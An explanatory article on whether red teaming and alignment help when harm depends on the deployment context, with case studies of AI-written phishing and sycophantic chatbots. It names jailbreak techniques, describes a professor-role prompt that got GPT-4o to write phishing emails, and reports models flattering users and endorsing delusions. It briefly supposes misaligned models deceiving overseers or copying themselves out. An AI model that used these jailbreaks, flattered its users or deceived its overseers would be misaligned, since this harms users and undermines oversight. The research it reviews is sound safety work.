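# Are red teaming and alignment of AI models useful when safety depends on more than the model?

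## What red teaming and alignment are, and why some say safety lies elsewhere

Red teaming and alignment are the two main ways AI companies try to make a model safe before they release it. Alignment means training the model itself to behave as the developer intends, which includes declining harmful requests. In red teaming, people or programs probe a model, or a product built on it, to find harmful behaviour and weaknesses that the developer can then fix.

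The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that companies and researchers had come to expect too much of red teaming and alignment. In their view, whether an output does harm depends largely on who uses it, for what purpose and in what setting. Because the model mostly lacks that information, they concluded that the main defences against misuse have to sit outside it. They thought red teaming and alignment were too narrow to amount to safety, but did not call them useless.

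### Model, system and deployment context

A model is a trained network, a program that turns an input into an output. A system is the model plus what a company builds around it in a product: filters, tools, permissions, monitoring and an interface. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing, web access and links to other applications. The deployment context is everything beyond the product: the users, their purposes, their organisations and the setting where they use it.

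Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for 800 words on the causes of the First World War. The model writes the essay, and the system around it may also filter the request and search the web. The essay might be used to settle an argument or to cheat on homework. That use is part of the context, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the model has no access to it.

One model can also be part of several systems. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a single set of trained parameters as two products, both described in its *System Card* (2026). Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has extra safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Whether the model will help with a dangerous task therefore depends on the product. Trained behaviour can also change with the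 instructions a product adds. In Anthropic's tests, the model without added instructions gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent predecessors, and the standing safety instructions that the company uses on its own website improved the results.

### How alignment training works

A language model starts out as a predictor of text. In pre-training the developer feeds it billions or trillions of examples, and it learns to continue them. Predicting the next word on a web page is a different task from doing what a user asks, helpfully and safely, and for that reason Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, called the original objective misaligned. Working mostly at OpenAI on the model GPT-3, they corrected it in three steps:

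1. A team of 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt from best to worst. With rankings for about 33,000 prompts, the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer and to express that as a score.
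3. Then came reinforcement learning. The language model answered some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores. This step needed no new human labels.

The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original with 175 billion. InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time on tasks where it had to stick to a given text, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked for respectful language, but showed no significant improvement on two tests of bias.

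This procedure does less than the word "alignment" suggests. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that it fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own contractors and researchers, and they made no claim about human values in general. Ratings are also an imperfect measure of how good an answer is, because raters make mistakes and have biases. Bengio and colleagues note that models trained this way sometimes pander to their users.

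AI has since taken over part of the rating. In 2023, Anthropic began training its Claude models with Constitutional AI, a technique that has grown into training around a long written account of how the model should behave. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, published in January 2026, Claude uses that document to write practice conversations and answers that follow it, and to rank possible responses. Anthropic can then train later versions on the results. The company also warns readers to expect a gap between the document and Claude's behavior. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to make its models reason at length before they answer, and says this helps them follow specific guidelines.

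### What a red team does before a release

A red team adapts its attacks on a model to whatever it finds, whereas a benchmark scores the model on a fixed set of questions. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe the attacker as playing an ill-intentioned user, under conditions that closely mirror those of real use. Beyond that core idea, people use the term loosely, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports no consensus on the scope of the exercise or how to judge it.

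Much of the work is the search for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get around its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues give several examples. An attacker can write the forbidden request in Morse code, or in a language such as Swahili that probably made up little of the training data. The attacker can also fill the prompt with invented examples of an assistant complying, or split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions and ask them in separate conversations. Many leading models now resist most of these attacks, but attackers keep finding new ones. A universal jailbreak is one that works across a wide range of harmful requests.

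The details vary by company, but red teaming usually starts with attacks by staff, specialists in fields such as biology or computer security, paid crowd workers, and sometimes volunteers from the public. *Reality Check* (2025) recommends using such volunteers to widen the range of risks tested. Companies also use AI to run more attacks, with one system generating them and a second judging whether each succeeded. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes this practice as routine. Outside evaluators get access too. Anthropic gives them versions of a model with and without its harmlessness training, so they can assess separately what the model can do and how well the training restrains it.

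The developer can then train the model on the successful attacks (adversarial training, where red teaming feeds back into alignment) or train a filter to catch them. Testers then attack again, because an update can reopen an old vulnerability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that before the company released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it tested whether its defenses still covered every jailbreak from earlier rounds and began a new wave of attacks with its latest automated attackers.

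A real attacker may put in far more effort than the red team did. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, therefore proposes giving the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a version of the system with looser ones. It also proposes keeping the red team separate from the people who built the safeguards, so that they are less likely to share blind spots. Even if this red team finds nothing, another team with different access or more time might. One crowd-sourced project that Bengio and colleagues cite collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

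### From experiment to routine, and the layers around the model

The two practices spread quickly. Ouyang and colleagues published their method in March 2022, and at the end of that year ChatGPT gave the general public a model trained in a similar way. In 2023 Anthropic adopted Constitutional AI, and the hacker convention DEF CON held a public red-teaming challenge for generative AI. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor cited companies' "big investments" in red teaming before release, and researchers' frantic attempts to fix brittle alignment, as signs of an assumption so common that people rarely stated it.

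Meanwhile, companies were adding safeguards outside the model, because models trained to refuse dangerous requests sometimes answer them anyway. A safety classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. Bengio and colleagues rate these classifiers as very effective against both misuse and accidents, though they need extra computing power and some attacks get past them. For Astra, OpenAI combines trained refusals with classifiers and a slower search for abuse that has already happened.

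This arrangement is called defence in depth. It combines several imperfect safeguards so that one catches what another misses. Bengio and colleagues compare it to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which stops an infectious disease alone. Some of the layers may have nothing to do with AI, such as controls on the chemicals that a biological attack would require. The approach depends on the layers failing independently. Three safeguards that each miss one attack in ten will together miss one in a thousand if their failures are unrelated. But if the same disguised attacks get past all three, they will together miss one in ten, as many as one safeguard would alone.

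### Three kinds of harm

How much any of this helps depends on how the harm comes about. Shah and colleagues sort risks by asking who, if anyone, means harm, and three of their categories matter here. (They set a fourth aside: harm that arises from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault.)

In misuse, a person uses an AI system for a bad purpose, such as attacking critical infrastructure. The model has little reliable information about the person or their intentions. Training a model to refuse works best when the request reveals the purpose, or when the content is harmful no matter who asks for it, as with sexual images of children. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make an exception for such images.

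Accidental harm is harm that nobody intended. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI agent running a power grid that doesn't know a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads the line and causes a blackout. To prevent such accidents, they look mostly to ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, gradual release, automatic checks on the AI's planned actions, and keeping it away from situations with extreme stakes. They also list making the model more capable, which is work on the model. They expect accidents to cause severe harm much less often than misuse or misalignment. By severe harm they mean harm that would significantly damage humanity, so this judgement doesn't cover bad advice to a single user.

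A model is misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not want. For example, it may give an answer that will satisfy a human overseer even though it has the information to tell that the answer is wrong. Because the fault is in the model, training addresses the cause. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls alignment the "primary lever" against misaligned behaviour and treats monitoring as an additional layer. Shah and colleagues likewise treat an aligned model as the first line of defence. Their second line is access limits and monitoring, which should hold even if the first has failed.

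Real incidents can mix the three. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company's computers.

### Sufficient, necessary, useful or useless

People who argue about whether red teaming and alignment "work" are often arguing about different claims, and there are at least four.

The boldest claim is that work on the model is enough, so a well-aligned, thoroughly tested model would be safe in anyone's hands and in any product. Almost nobody defends this. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) probably comes closest. It attributes most foreseeable cases of unsafe AI to a model's harmful values, its limited knowledge, or a lack of the wisdom to act well on good values and knowledge. But that knowledge includes the context in which people are using the model, which Narayanan and Kapoor say the model lacks. Both sides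 see this gap but disagree about how far a better model could close it. Anthropic does not rely on the constitution alone and keeps separate safeguards against misuse.

A weaker claim is that work on the model is necessary because no set of outside defences could make up for a badly behaved model. OpenAI comes close to saying this about misalignment. It monitors Astra's reasoning and actions and automatically stops those that look unauthorised, but says these safeguards "cannot replace good alignment" as capabilities increase. The claim looks too strong if it is meant to cover every harm. An AI agent that cannot affect anything outside a sealed test environment can do only limited damage whatever its training, though it also cannot do much of the work people want from it.

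Measurements count against the opposite claim, that the work is useless. In OpenAI's tests with cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Refusal rates don't directly measure harm prevented, however. If an attacker could make five independent attempts at those rates, the chance of at least one success would fall from about 93% to about 36%. Real attempts are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show a real gain that an attacker could still overcome by trying repeatedly. Part of the value of alignment therefore depends on what surrounds the model. The gain grows if the company also watches for repeated attempts and closes the account, because each refused attempt then increases the attacker's risk of losing access.

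Nearly everyone accepts that red teaming and alignment are useful, but they disagree about how useful, against which harms, and whether the benefits justify the drawbacks. Safeguards can interrupt legitimate work, and OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to create more friction at launch than it ultimately intends. The work also takes time that the same people could spend on other things. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that most research on reducing harm from current AI systems targets the development of models. Narayanan and Kapoor would put more of the next effort into defences at the places where attacks land, and *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) recommends that red teams attack whole systems instead of models alone. Whether they are right probably depends on the harm. Another month of alignment training may greatly benefit a company about to give an AI agent access to its own servers,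 but it would do much less to stop a malicious user who needs only ordinary, well-written text from the model.

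## Phishing emails: a harm the model cannot recognise

A phishing email tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment, or into giving away a password. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors the email to one person, using details such as a current project or a colleague's name. Phishing is the first example in *AI safety is not a model property*, and it illustrates most of the essay's general argument.

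### The argument and its limits

In small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails tailored to an individual from public information. To refuse, a model would need information showing that the email was malicious, but the text can look like an everyday message between colleagues. For example, it might tell someone that a project has an urgent deadline and ask them to click on a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, or the attached file, which the person asking for the email has no reason to give the model. A model that could never write a phishing email would therefore have to refuse to write any emails, including marketing and ordinary office reminders.

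Jailbreaks are a separate problem, which Narayanan and Kapoor thought developers might be able to fix. An attacker who asks for a polite reminder about a deadline hasn't bypassed the model's training, because even a perfectly aligned model would write the reminder. Similarly, a propagandist can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is mainly about misuse, which in their essay includes students cheating on homework. They think it applies less strongly to bias, accidents and attacks that feed a model deceptive input. They exclude the harm people suffer by relying on a flawed model for legal or medical advice, where they agree that studying the model makes sense. Within misuse, they also make exceptions for memorised copyrighted text and sexual images of children. They write that "our point is not that red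 teaming or aligning models is useless".

Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed a further exception, sexual images of people who had not consented. A reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether someone consented, so the case is just like phishing. They accepted the correction, but added that many developers reasonably choose to refuse all nude images, whereas refusing all emails would be hard to justify. So the argument depends on how much harm it does to turn innocent users away, as well as on what information the model has. Refusing all requests for sexual images of children does no such harm, because none of those requests are innocent.

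They draw four recommendations from this:

1. Put the main defences where attackers use a model's output. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of known malicious links.
2. Judge a model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what existing models and other tools already allow.
3. Use red teaming as an early warning. Asking whether someone could misuse a model is pointless, since the answer is always yes. Red teams should find out what attackers have newly become able to do, such as automating a whole attack from researching the victim to hiding the traces, so that defenders can prepare.
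4. Let third parties lead this work. A developer that finds its model giving out dangerous information can change the behaviour and avoid bad press. If it builds the best hacking system it can from its own model, it may find a danger it has no way to remove, and would then have to release the model knowing about it.

### The argument in numbers

Let r(x) be the probability that a model refuses a request with the text x. The share of requests it refuses from malicious or innocent users is the average of r(x) over the texts that group sends. If both groups send the same texts in the same proportions, the model refuses the same share of requests from each. This is also true of a more intelligent model, because its decision still depends only on x.

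Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests for emails, of which 1,000 are malicious. A rule based only on the text that stops 90% of the malicious requests will also refuse 90% of the 999,000 innocent ones, which is 899,100 requests. Now suppose the company has a signal from outside the text, such as a link between the account and a known criminal group, that catches 90% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. Refusing every flagged request would block 9,990 innocent requests, a ninetieth as many, but still about eleven times the 900 malicious requests blocked. The company might therefore prefer to use the signal to choose which accounts to review.

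Some phishers say openly that they want to defraud someone, so real malicious and innocent requests are not worded identically. The gap between the refusal rates for the two groups can't exceed the share of malicious requests whose wording has no innocent counterpart, which statisticians call the total variation distance. If 80% of the wording overlaps, the gap is at most 20 percentage points. A model that refuses 90% of the malicious requests must then refuse at least 70% of the innocent ones, or 699,300. Phishers can also increase the overlap by changing their wording once they learn which phrases a model refuses.

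Current models sometimes help with phishing even when the request states its purpose. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, put 40 prompts to each of six leading models. GPT-5 and Claude were the least likely to help. Each of the other four complied at least 70% of the time with at least one of four styles of prompt. In one case a Meta model wrote an email offering pensioners free coffee, although the prompt said that the goal was to scam them for money. That prompt gave the model enough context to refuse, and better training could prevent such failures. But another prompt asked only for a message from a grandchild in distress who needs money quickly, which a novelist or a real grandchild might also request.

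Training does hinder people who openly ask for phishing emails. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) reports that only 88 of about 300 phishing emails written by ChatGPT and Llama were good enough to use, and attributes this to the models' guardrails. Yet even an open request may not be malicious, because many employers send fake phishing emails to train their staff. For *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), Francia, Hansen and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-4o that it was a cybersecurity professor simulating an attack for students. Given those instructions, which a criminal could also type, it returned all but 4 of the 1,440 emails they requested.

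### How well AI-written phishing works

The best evidence comes from *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment that included 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its regular phishing training. The researchers gave their program only an employee's email address. It searched the web for the address, used language models to condense the top five results into a profile of the person, picked a plausible sender from a list of invented ones, and wrote the email. For comparison, a senior researcher wrote 100 personalised emails by hand, with five minutes to research each person and two minutes to write. Other employees received a generic email, written either by a person or by AI.

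| Type of email | People targeted | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised, written by a person | 100 | 24.2% |
| Personalised, written by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |

The human expert did much better than the AI, but spent about half an hour per click. The AI emails cost about $0.03 each, or roughly 30 cents a click. An attacker who needs only one employee to click would probably choose the cheaper AI emails and send thousands.

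The true advantage of personalisation could be smaller or larger than the table suggests. It could be smaller because only people with information online could receive a personalised email, and these people may click more whatever the email says. In small control groups drawn from them, generic emails did better than average, reaching 7.6% in one group. The advantage could be larger because the university had warned everyone that a phishing exercise was coming, and because the models were small ones running on the researchers' own computer, far weaker than the best models of 2026. In a brief trial, ChatGPT produced better profiles than these models did.

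A smaller experiment found no gap between AI and human experts. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), 54% of participants clicked on fully automated emails, 54% on emails by human experts, 56% on AI emails that a person had checked and improved, and 12% on a control email. The first three rates are far above the 10% from Germany, but the study had only 101 participants across four groups, so one person could change a group's rate by several points. The results first appeared two years earlier, in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024).

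Click rates from different studies are hard to compare because they depend heavily on the audience and the story. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) reports a test inside a large educational organisation, where 12.7% of recipients of AI-written emails clicked and 5.1% entered data. One topical AI-written email had a click rate of 17.6%, while a more commonplace one had 0.5%. Heiding and Lermen sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 of them (11%) clicked at least once. Before ChatGPT, employees in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) clicked on 12.5% of 192,840 simulated phishing emails that their organisation sent between 2016 and 2020. A click rate of 10% or 12% is therefore nothing new for phishing, but AI has made the emails cheaper to personalise.

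Personal details help the attacker most when they are right. Francia and colleagues showed 180 American workers emails that drew on increasing amounts of information about their jobs. The share of responses in which people said they would click rose from 31.9%, when the model was given only the workplace, to 43.0%, when it was also given the person's name, duties, a colleague and a shared project. Participants knew that the emails were fake, so these aren't real click rates. They explained that wrong details made them suspicious (one said "I don't do lesson plans"), as did requests that would normally arrive by phone or on Microsoft Teams. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants also rated AI emails built from social media data as more realistic and less suspicious than samples of real phishing.

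### What filters and account monitoring catch

Narayanan and Kapoor called email scanners and lists of malicious links the best defences against phishing, whoever writes the emails. Filters do very well against bulk spam. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) repeats a figure of 99.9% for Google's spam detection. But most spam is not carefully written phishing. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites earlier research in which Gmail's filter and two other widely used filters caught substantially fewer emails after a language model rephrased them.

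The result from the German university is worse. Its commercial filter flagged 1 of the 3,949 emails that Czybik and colleagues tested. This supports the essay's premise that phishing emails look like ordinary emails, but it also raises a problem for the essay's first recommendation, because a filter that judges an email's wording faces the same problem as the model that wrote it. The test was harder for the filter than a real attack would be, because the links led to harmless training pages and there was no malicious page or file to find. The researchers also noticed that the names of their invented senders kept recurring, and that a filter could have blocked the whole campaign once someone spotted those names.

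Language models may be better filters. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, sorted 381 emails into phishing and legitimate with 97.25% accuracy and no false alarms. No model could do this if phishing and legitimate emails were identical, so the strict version of the argument is false for at least that collection. But the sample is too small to establish a low rate of false alarms. Even if all 381 emails had been legitimate, seeing no false alarms would be compatible with a true rate of almost 0.8%, at which a large provider would lose a lot of legitimate mail. Attackers would also adapt, since, as Heiding and Lermen point out, they can use the same models to revise an email until it passes.

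Staff are another source of information. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), which followed 14,733 employees of one company for 15 months, found that employees' reports could expose a new phishing campaign quickly. Personalisation may weaken this defence. Francia and colleagues found that, among responses in which people would not click, the share choosing to report the email fell from 37% to 28% as the emails became more personal, and more people chose to delete them instead.

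Since some people will always click, Czybik and colleagues focus mainly on limiting the damage afterwards. They recommend a second login step, so that a stolen password isn't enough to get in, and tight limits on what each account can reach. Heiding and Lermen also propose cryptographic proof of who sent an email and identity checks for anyone buying a web domain. None of these studies measured how much such defences reduce the damage from AI-written phishing.

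AI companies can also look for phishers among their own users. Narayanan and Kapoor expected this to be much easier than training a model to refuse, because an investigator can examine hundreds of requests together, after an attack has shown what they were for. The gain from combining evidence can be large. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a phisher, and each of its requests is twice as likely to come from a phisher as from an innocent user. One such request is almost no evidence. Ten of them, if they were independent, would multiply the odds by 1,024 and make it about even that the account is malicious. (These numbers are invented too, and requests from one account are rarely independent.)

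Investigators can also use facts that never appear in a conversation. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a group of accounts that used ChatGPT to write short, formal emails from invented academics and businesspeople. At least one account was registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. OpenAI banned the accounts. Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year, combining records of what each account did with outside intelligence. It found 8.6% less phishing in the second half of the year than in the first, but a count of banned accounts can't show whether phishers gave up, moved elsewhere or got better at hiding.

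Neither company says what share of phishers it catches, so outsiders can't tell whether account monitoring comes close to the 90% in the invented example. Account monitoring also can't catch someone who runs a model on their own computer, as Czybik and colleagues did. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that attackers seldom limit themselves to one platform and sometimes use several AI models, so each company may see only part of an operation.

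### Replies to the essay, and models that see more

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that safety measures sometimes make sense in the model and sometimes in the system or its surroundings. He thinks that finding the best place in each case takes skill, and that blanket statements ruling out one or the other don't help. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions and want defences to be "primarily" outside the model. Still, their title is a blanket statement, and O'Keefe's view fits the evidence on phishing better. A model should refuse someone who says they want to rob pensioners, and it can do so with almost no downside for anyone else.

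One commenter on the essay argued that low marginal risk doesn't excuse companies from acting, because they have good reasons to hold their products to a higher standard than what is already on the internet. That seems right when acting has little downside, as with refusing openly criminal requests. The argument is weaker for refusing to write large numbers of ordinary emails, particularly if phishers can easily get them written elsewhere.

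A law teacher objected that people can misuse planes and drugs as well, and society still regulates the properties of both so that they are safe in ordinary and even slightly careless use. The comparison works well for accidents. It works to some extent for deliberate misuse too, since airlines responded to hijackings with stronger cockpit doors as well as stricter passenger screening. But a cockpit door stops hijackers without keeping passengers off the plane. The equivalent for email would be a feature that hinders phishers and leaves marketers alone, and nobody has found one that works on the text by itself. (Other readers asked about models that do harm without any malicious user, which the essay's argument about misuse doesn't address.)

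Another comment asked how a model could be as intelligent as a human and yet unable to tell what a person wants it for. A brilliant copywriter who received the same single request from a stranger would be no better able to tell, because intelligence can't make up for missing information about the stranger. The copywriter might ask who the client was, and some AI companies now make similar checks on users who want riskier capabilities.

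Models now receive far more context than they did in 2024, when the typical user pasted a request into a chat window. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a suspected Russian espionage group that used AI to register web domains, set up the servers for a phishing campaign, send the emails and watch for successful break-ins. The group also used AI to sort the stolen data and to rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it. This is close to the fully automated attack for which Narayanan and Kapoor wanted an early warning. But their main premise fails here, because the evidence of malice was in the work itself. Better training might have led the model to refuse more of that work, but in this case Anthropic's investigators found and disrupted the operation.

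A careful attacker can hide the context from the model by asking for the email in one conversation and setting up the server in another, or with another company's model. The recipient wants the model to have that context, and an assistant with access to the whole mailbox could check whether the supposed colleague has written before, whether the project exists and whether the link goes where such links usually go. The extra context is therefore more dependable on the receiving side, provided that the assistant works properly, which isn't guaranteed. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026), AI agents that screened email missed more than 97% of phishing under the worst instructions the researchers could devise.

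## Chatbots that flatter or harm their own users

A chatbot can harm a user who has no bad purpose by insulting them, approving a reckless decision or encouraging a delusion. A model is better placed to prevent this than to stop phishing, because these users have less reason to hide what is going on and the conversation often contains warning signs.

### What alignment did for ordinary users

In *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, Narayanan, Kapoor and the philosopher Seth Lazar credit alignment with making chatbots fit for the public. GPT-3 could already write homework essays, but it repeated offensive stereotypes from its training data to people who hadn't asked for them. In one study, the opening words "Two Muslims walked into a" were enough to elicit such stereotypes. A couple of weeks before ChatGPT came out, Meta released its Galactica model, then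 withdrew it within days because it tended to produce biased nonsense. Narayanan and colleagues think reinforcement learning from human ratings has largely solved this problem. Chatbots can still produce such text, but usually only when someone deliberately tricks them into it.

That goes further than the early measurements, in which InstructGPT was only modestly less toxic than GPT-3. If the essay is right, much of the improvement came from later rounds of training.

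The essay also argues that alignment is useful against casual bad actors, though pointless against attackers with the skill or money to train or modify their own model. For example, a teenager who wants dozens of abusive messages that seem to come from different people probably won't install and modify a model. They will use a product, and the company behind it can lock its settings, scan for known jailbreaks and ban accounts. None of these defences is reliable, but alignment makes each harder to get around.

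How much an occasional failure matters depends on its consequences. A single hole in software security can be catastrophic, while one missed post in social media moderation usually does little damage, although many add up. Narayanan and colleagues think moderation is the better comparison for a chatbot that only writes text, though not for an assistant with access to private data. Alignment does well compared with moderation. Moderators mostly react after a post has appeared, with a lot of manual work, while an aligned model can often recognise a harmful request that its developers never thought of. If it fails, the company can still read the logs and block the user, much as a social network would.

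The comparison works for the abusive teenager but less well for a user in crisis. One reply to a suicidal person can matter enormously, and a moderator who reads it the next day may be too late. The essay acknowledges that alignment is hard to get right and that some aligned chatbots have been harmful anyway. It adds that alignment "doesn't matter if the product concept is itself creepy".

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

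OpenAI discovered how hard alignment is to get right when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, which means it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder, asked for encouragement to go hungry, and got it.

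The fault came from training. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. This update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

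OpenAI gives no figures, but invented ones show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the frank answer scores 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering one scores 0.6 + 0.3w. Training favours the frank answer until w reaches one third. If w starts at 0, two changes that each raise it by 0.2 would both pass if tested separately, but together they would raise it to 0.4, and training would favour the flattering answer.

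OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem for several reasons:

- Its automated tests covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests that decided whether to release a model tracked sycophancy.
- Its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, plus high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI kept red teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new product features.
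- In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares the results, people seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy.

The company trusted its good metrics over a few people's unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

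A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because it would only have measured users' preference for sycophancy more precisely. For *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a franker one. Those who got the sycophantic one rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The problem also went well beyond one update, since the 11 leading models that Cheng and colleagues tested affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did.

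OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had recognised the fault from users' feedback and its own monitoring. Late that night it removed much of the effect by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the product gives the model. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a fault that lasted a few days could reach many people.

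Alignment training was therefore both the cause and most of the remedy. The version that OpenAI restored had also been through alignment training, but with a better balance of rewards. The new system prompt helped temporarily, but the company still thought it had to replace the model. An outside filter would probably not have caught this fault reliably, because most flattering replies are harmless individually. Monitoring and the ability to restore an old version were still essential, since OpenAI saw the full problem only once people were using the model. The programmer Willison (2025) compared the company's account to a good report on a service outage.

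OpenAI then changed its release process. It added tests for sycophancy and promised to hold back a model over problems of behaviour or personality, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. These are all ways of testing the model, but for different problems from those that ordinary red teaming targets. A tester who plays a criminal may never find out how a model treats someone who is lonely, angry or losing touch with reality.

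### How models respond to distress and delusions

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly, using chat logs from 18 people who had suffered delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. The researchers gave other models the same conversations up to a certain message and had each write the next reply. Another AI model then judged whether the reply showed any of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or helping the user towards harm.

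| Model | Delusion-related replies | Replies that facilitated harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots in the logs | 86.2% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | under 1% |

These rates are far higher than in ordinary use because the researchers picked conversations in which the original chatbot had behaved badly, so they are more useful for comparing models. GPT-4o did worse on delusions than the older GPT-4 Turbo, at 32.3%, and GPT-5.4 did much better than either, so training at one company first made the problem worse and then reduced it. But a good score on one measure can mislead. The small model Qwen3.5-9B rarely fed delusions, but it discouraged harm in only 5.0% of the relevant replies, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4. The judge model agreed with human ratings only about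 78% of the time.

Models did worse as conversations got longer. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages, models failed to discourage self-harm in users with suicidal thoughts 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. A test that uses one alarming message would miss this, as well as the effects of memory between conversations, which the replays also left out. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that the same model can behave differently in the ChatGPT product and through the API, the interface programmers use. It found ChatGPT-5 less likely than ChatGPT-4o to reinforce delusions, but still sycophantic.

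The differences between developers are large too. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations with distressed users, some of whom also had delusions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of turns. Llama-3.3-70B, whose parameters anyone can download, did so in 41%, and three smaller downloadable models did so in 53% to 61%. The models detected distress about equally well whether or not the user had a delusion, but some were up to 4.5 times less likely to direct users with delusions to help.

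Aquilina and colleagues tried to correct this with extra instructions. Asking a model to assess the user's distress before replying did not make it less likely to confirm delusions. Asking it to check for a delusion and then plan its reply helped, but the most vulnerable models did not perform the check reliably. Extra instructions in a product are therefore a poor substitute for a good model, at least when the same model has to follow them.

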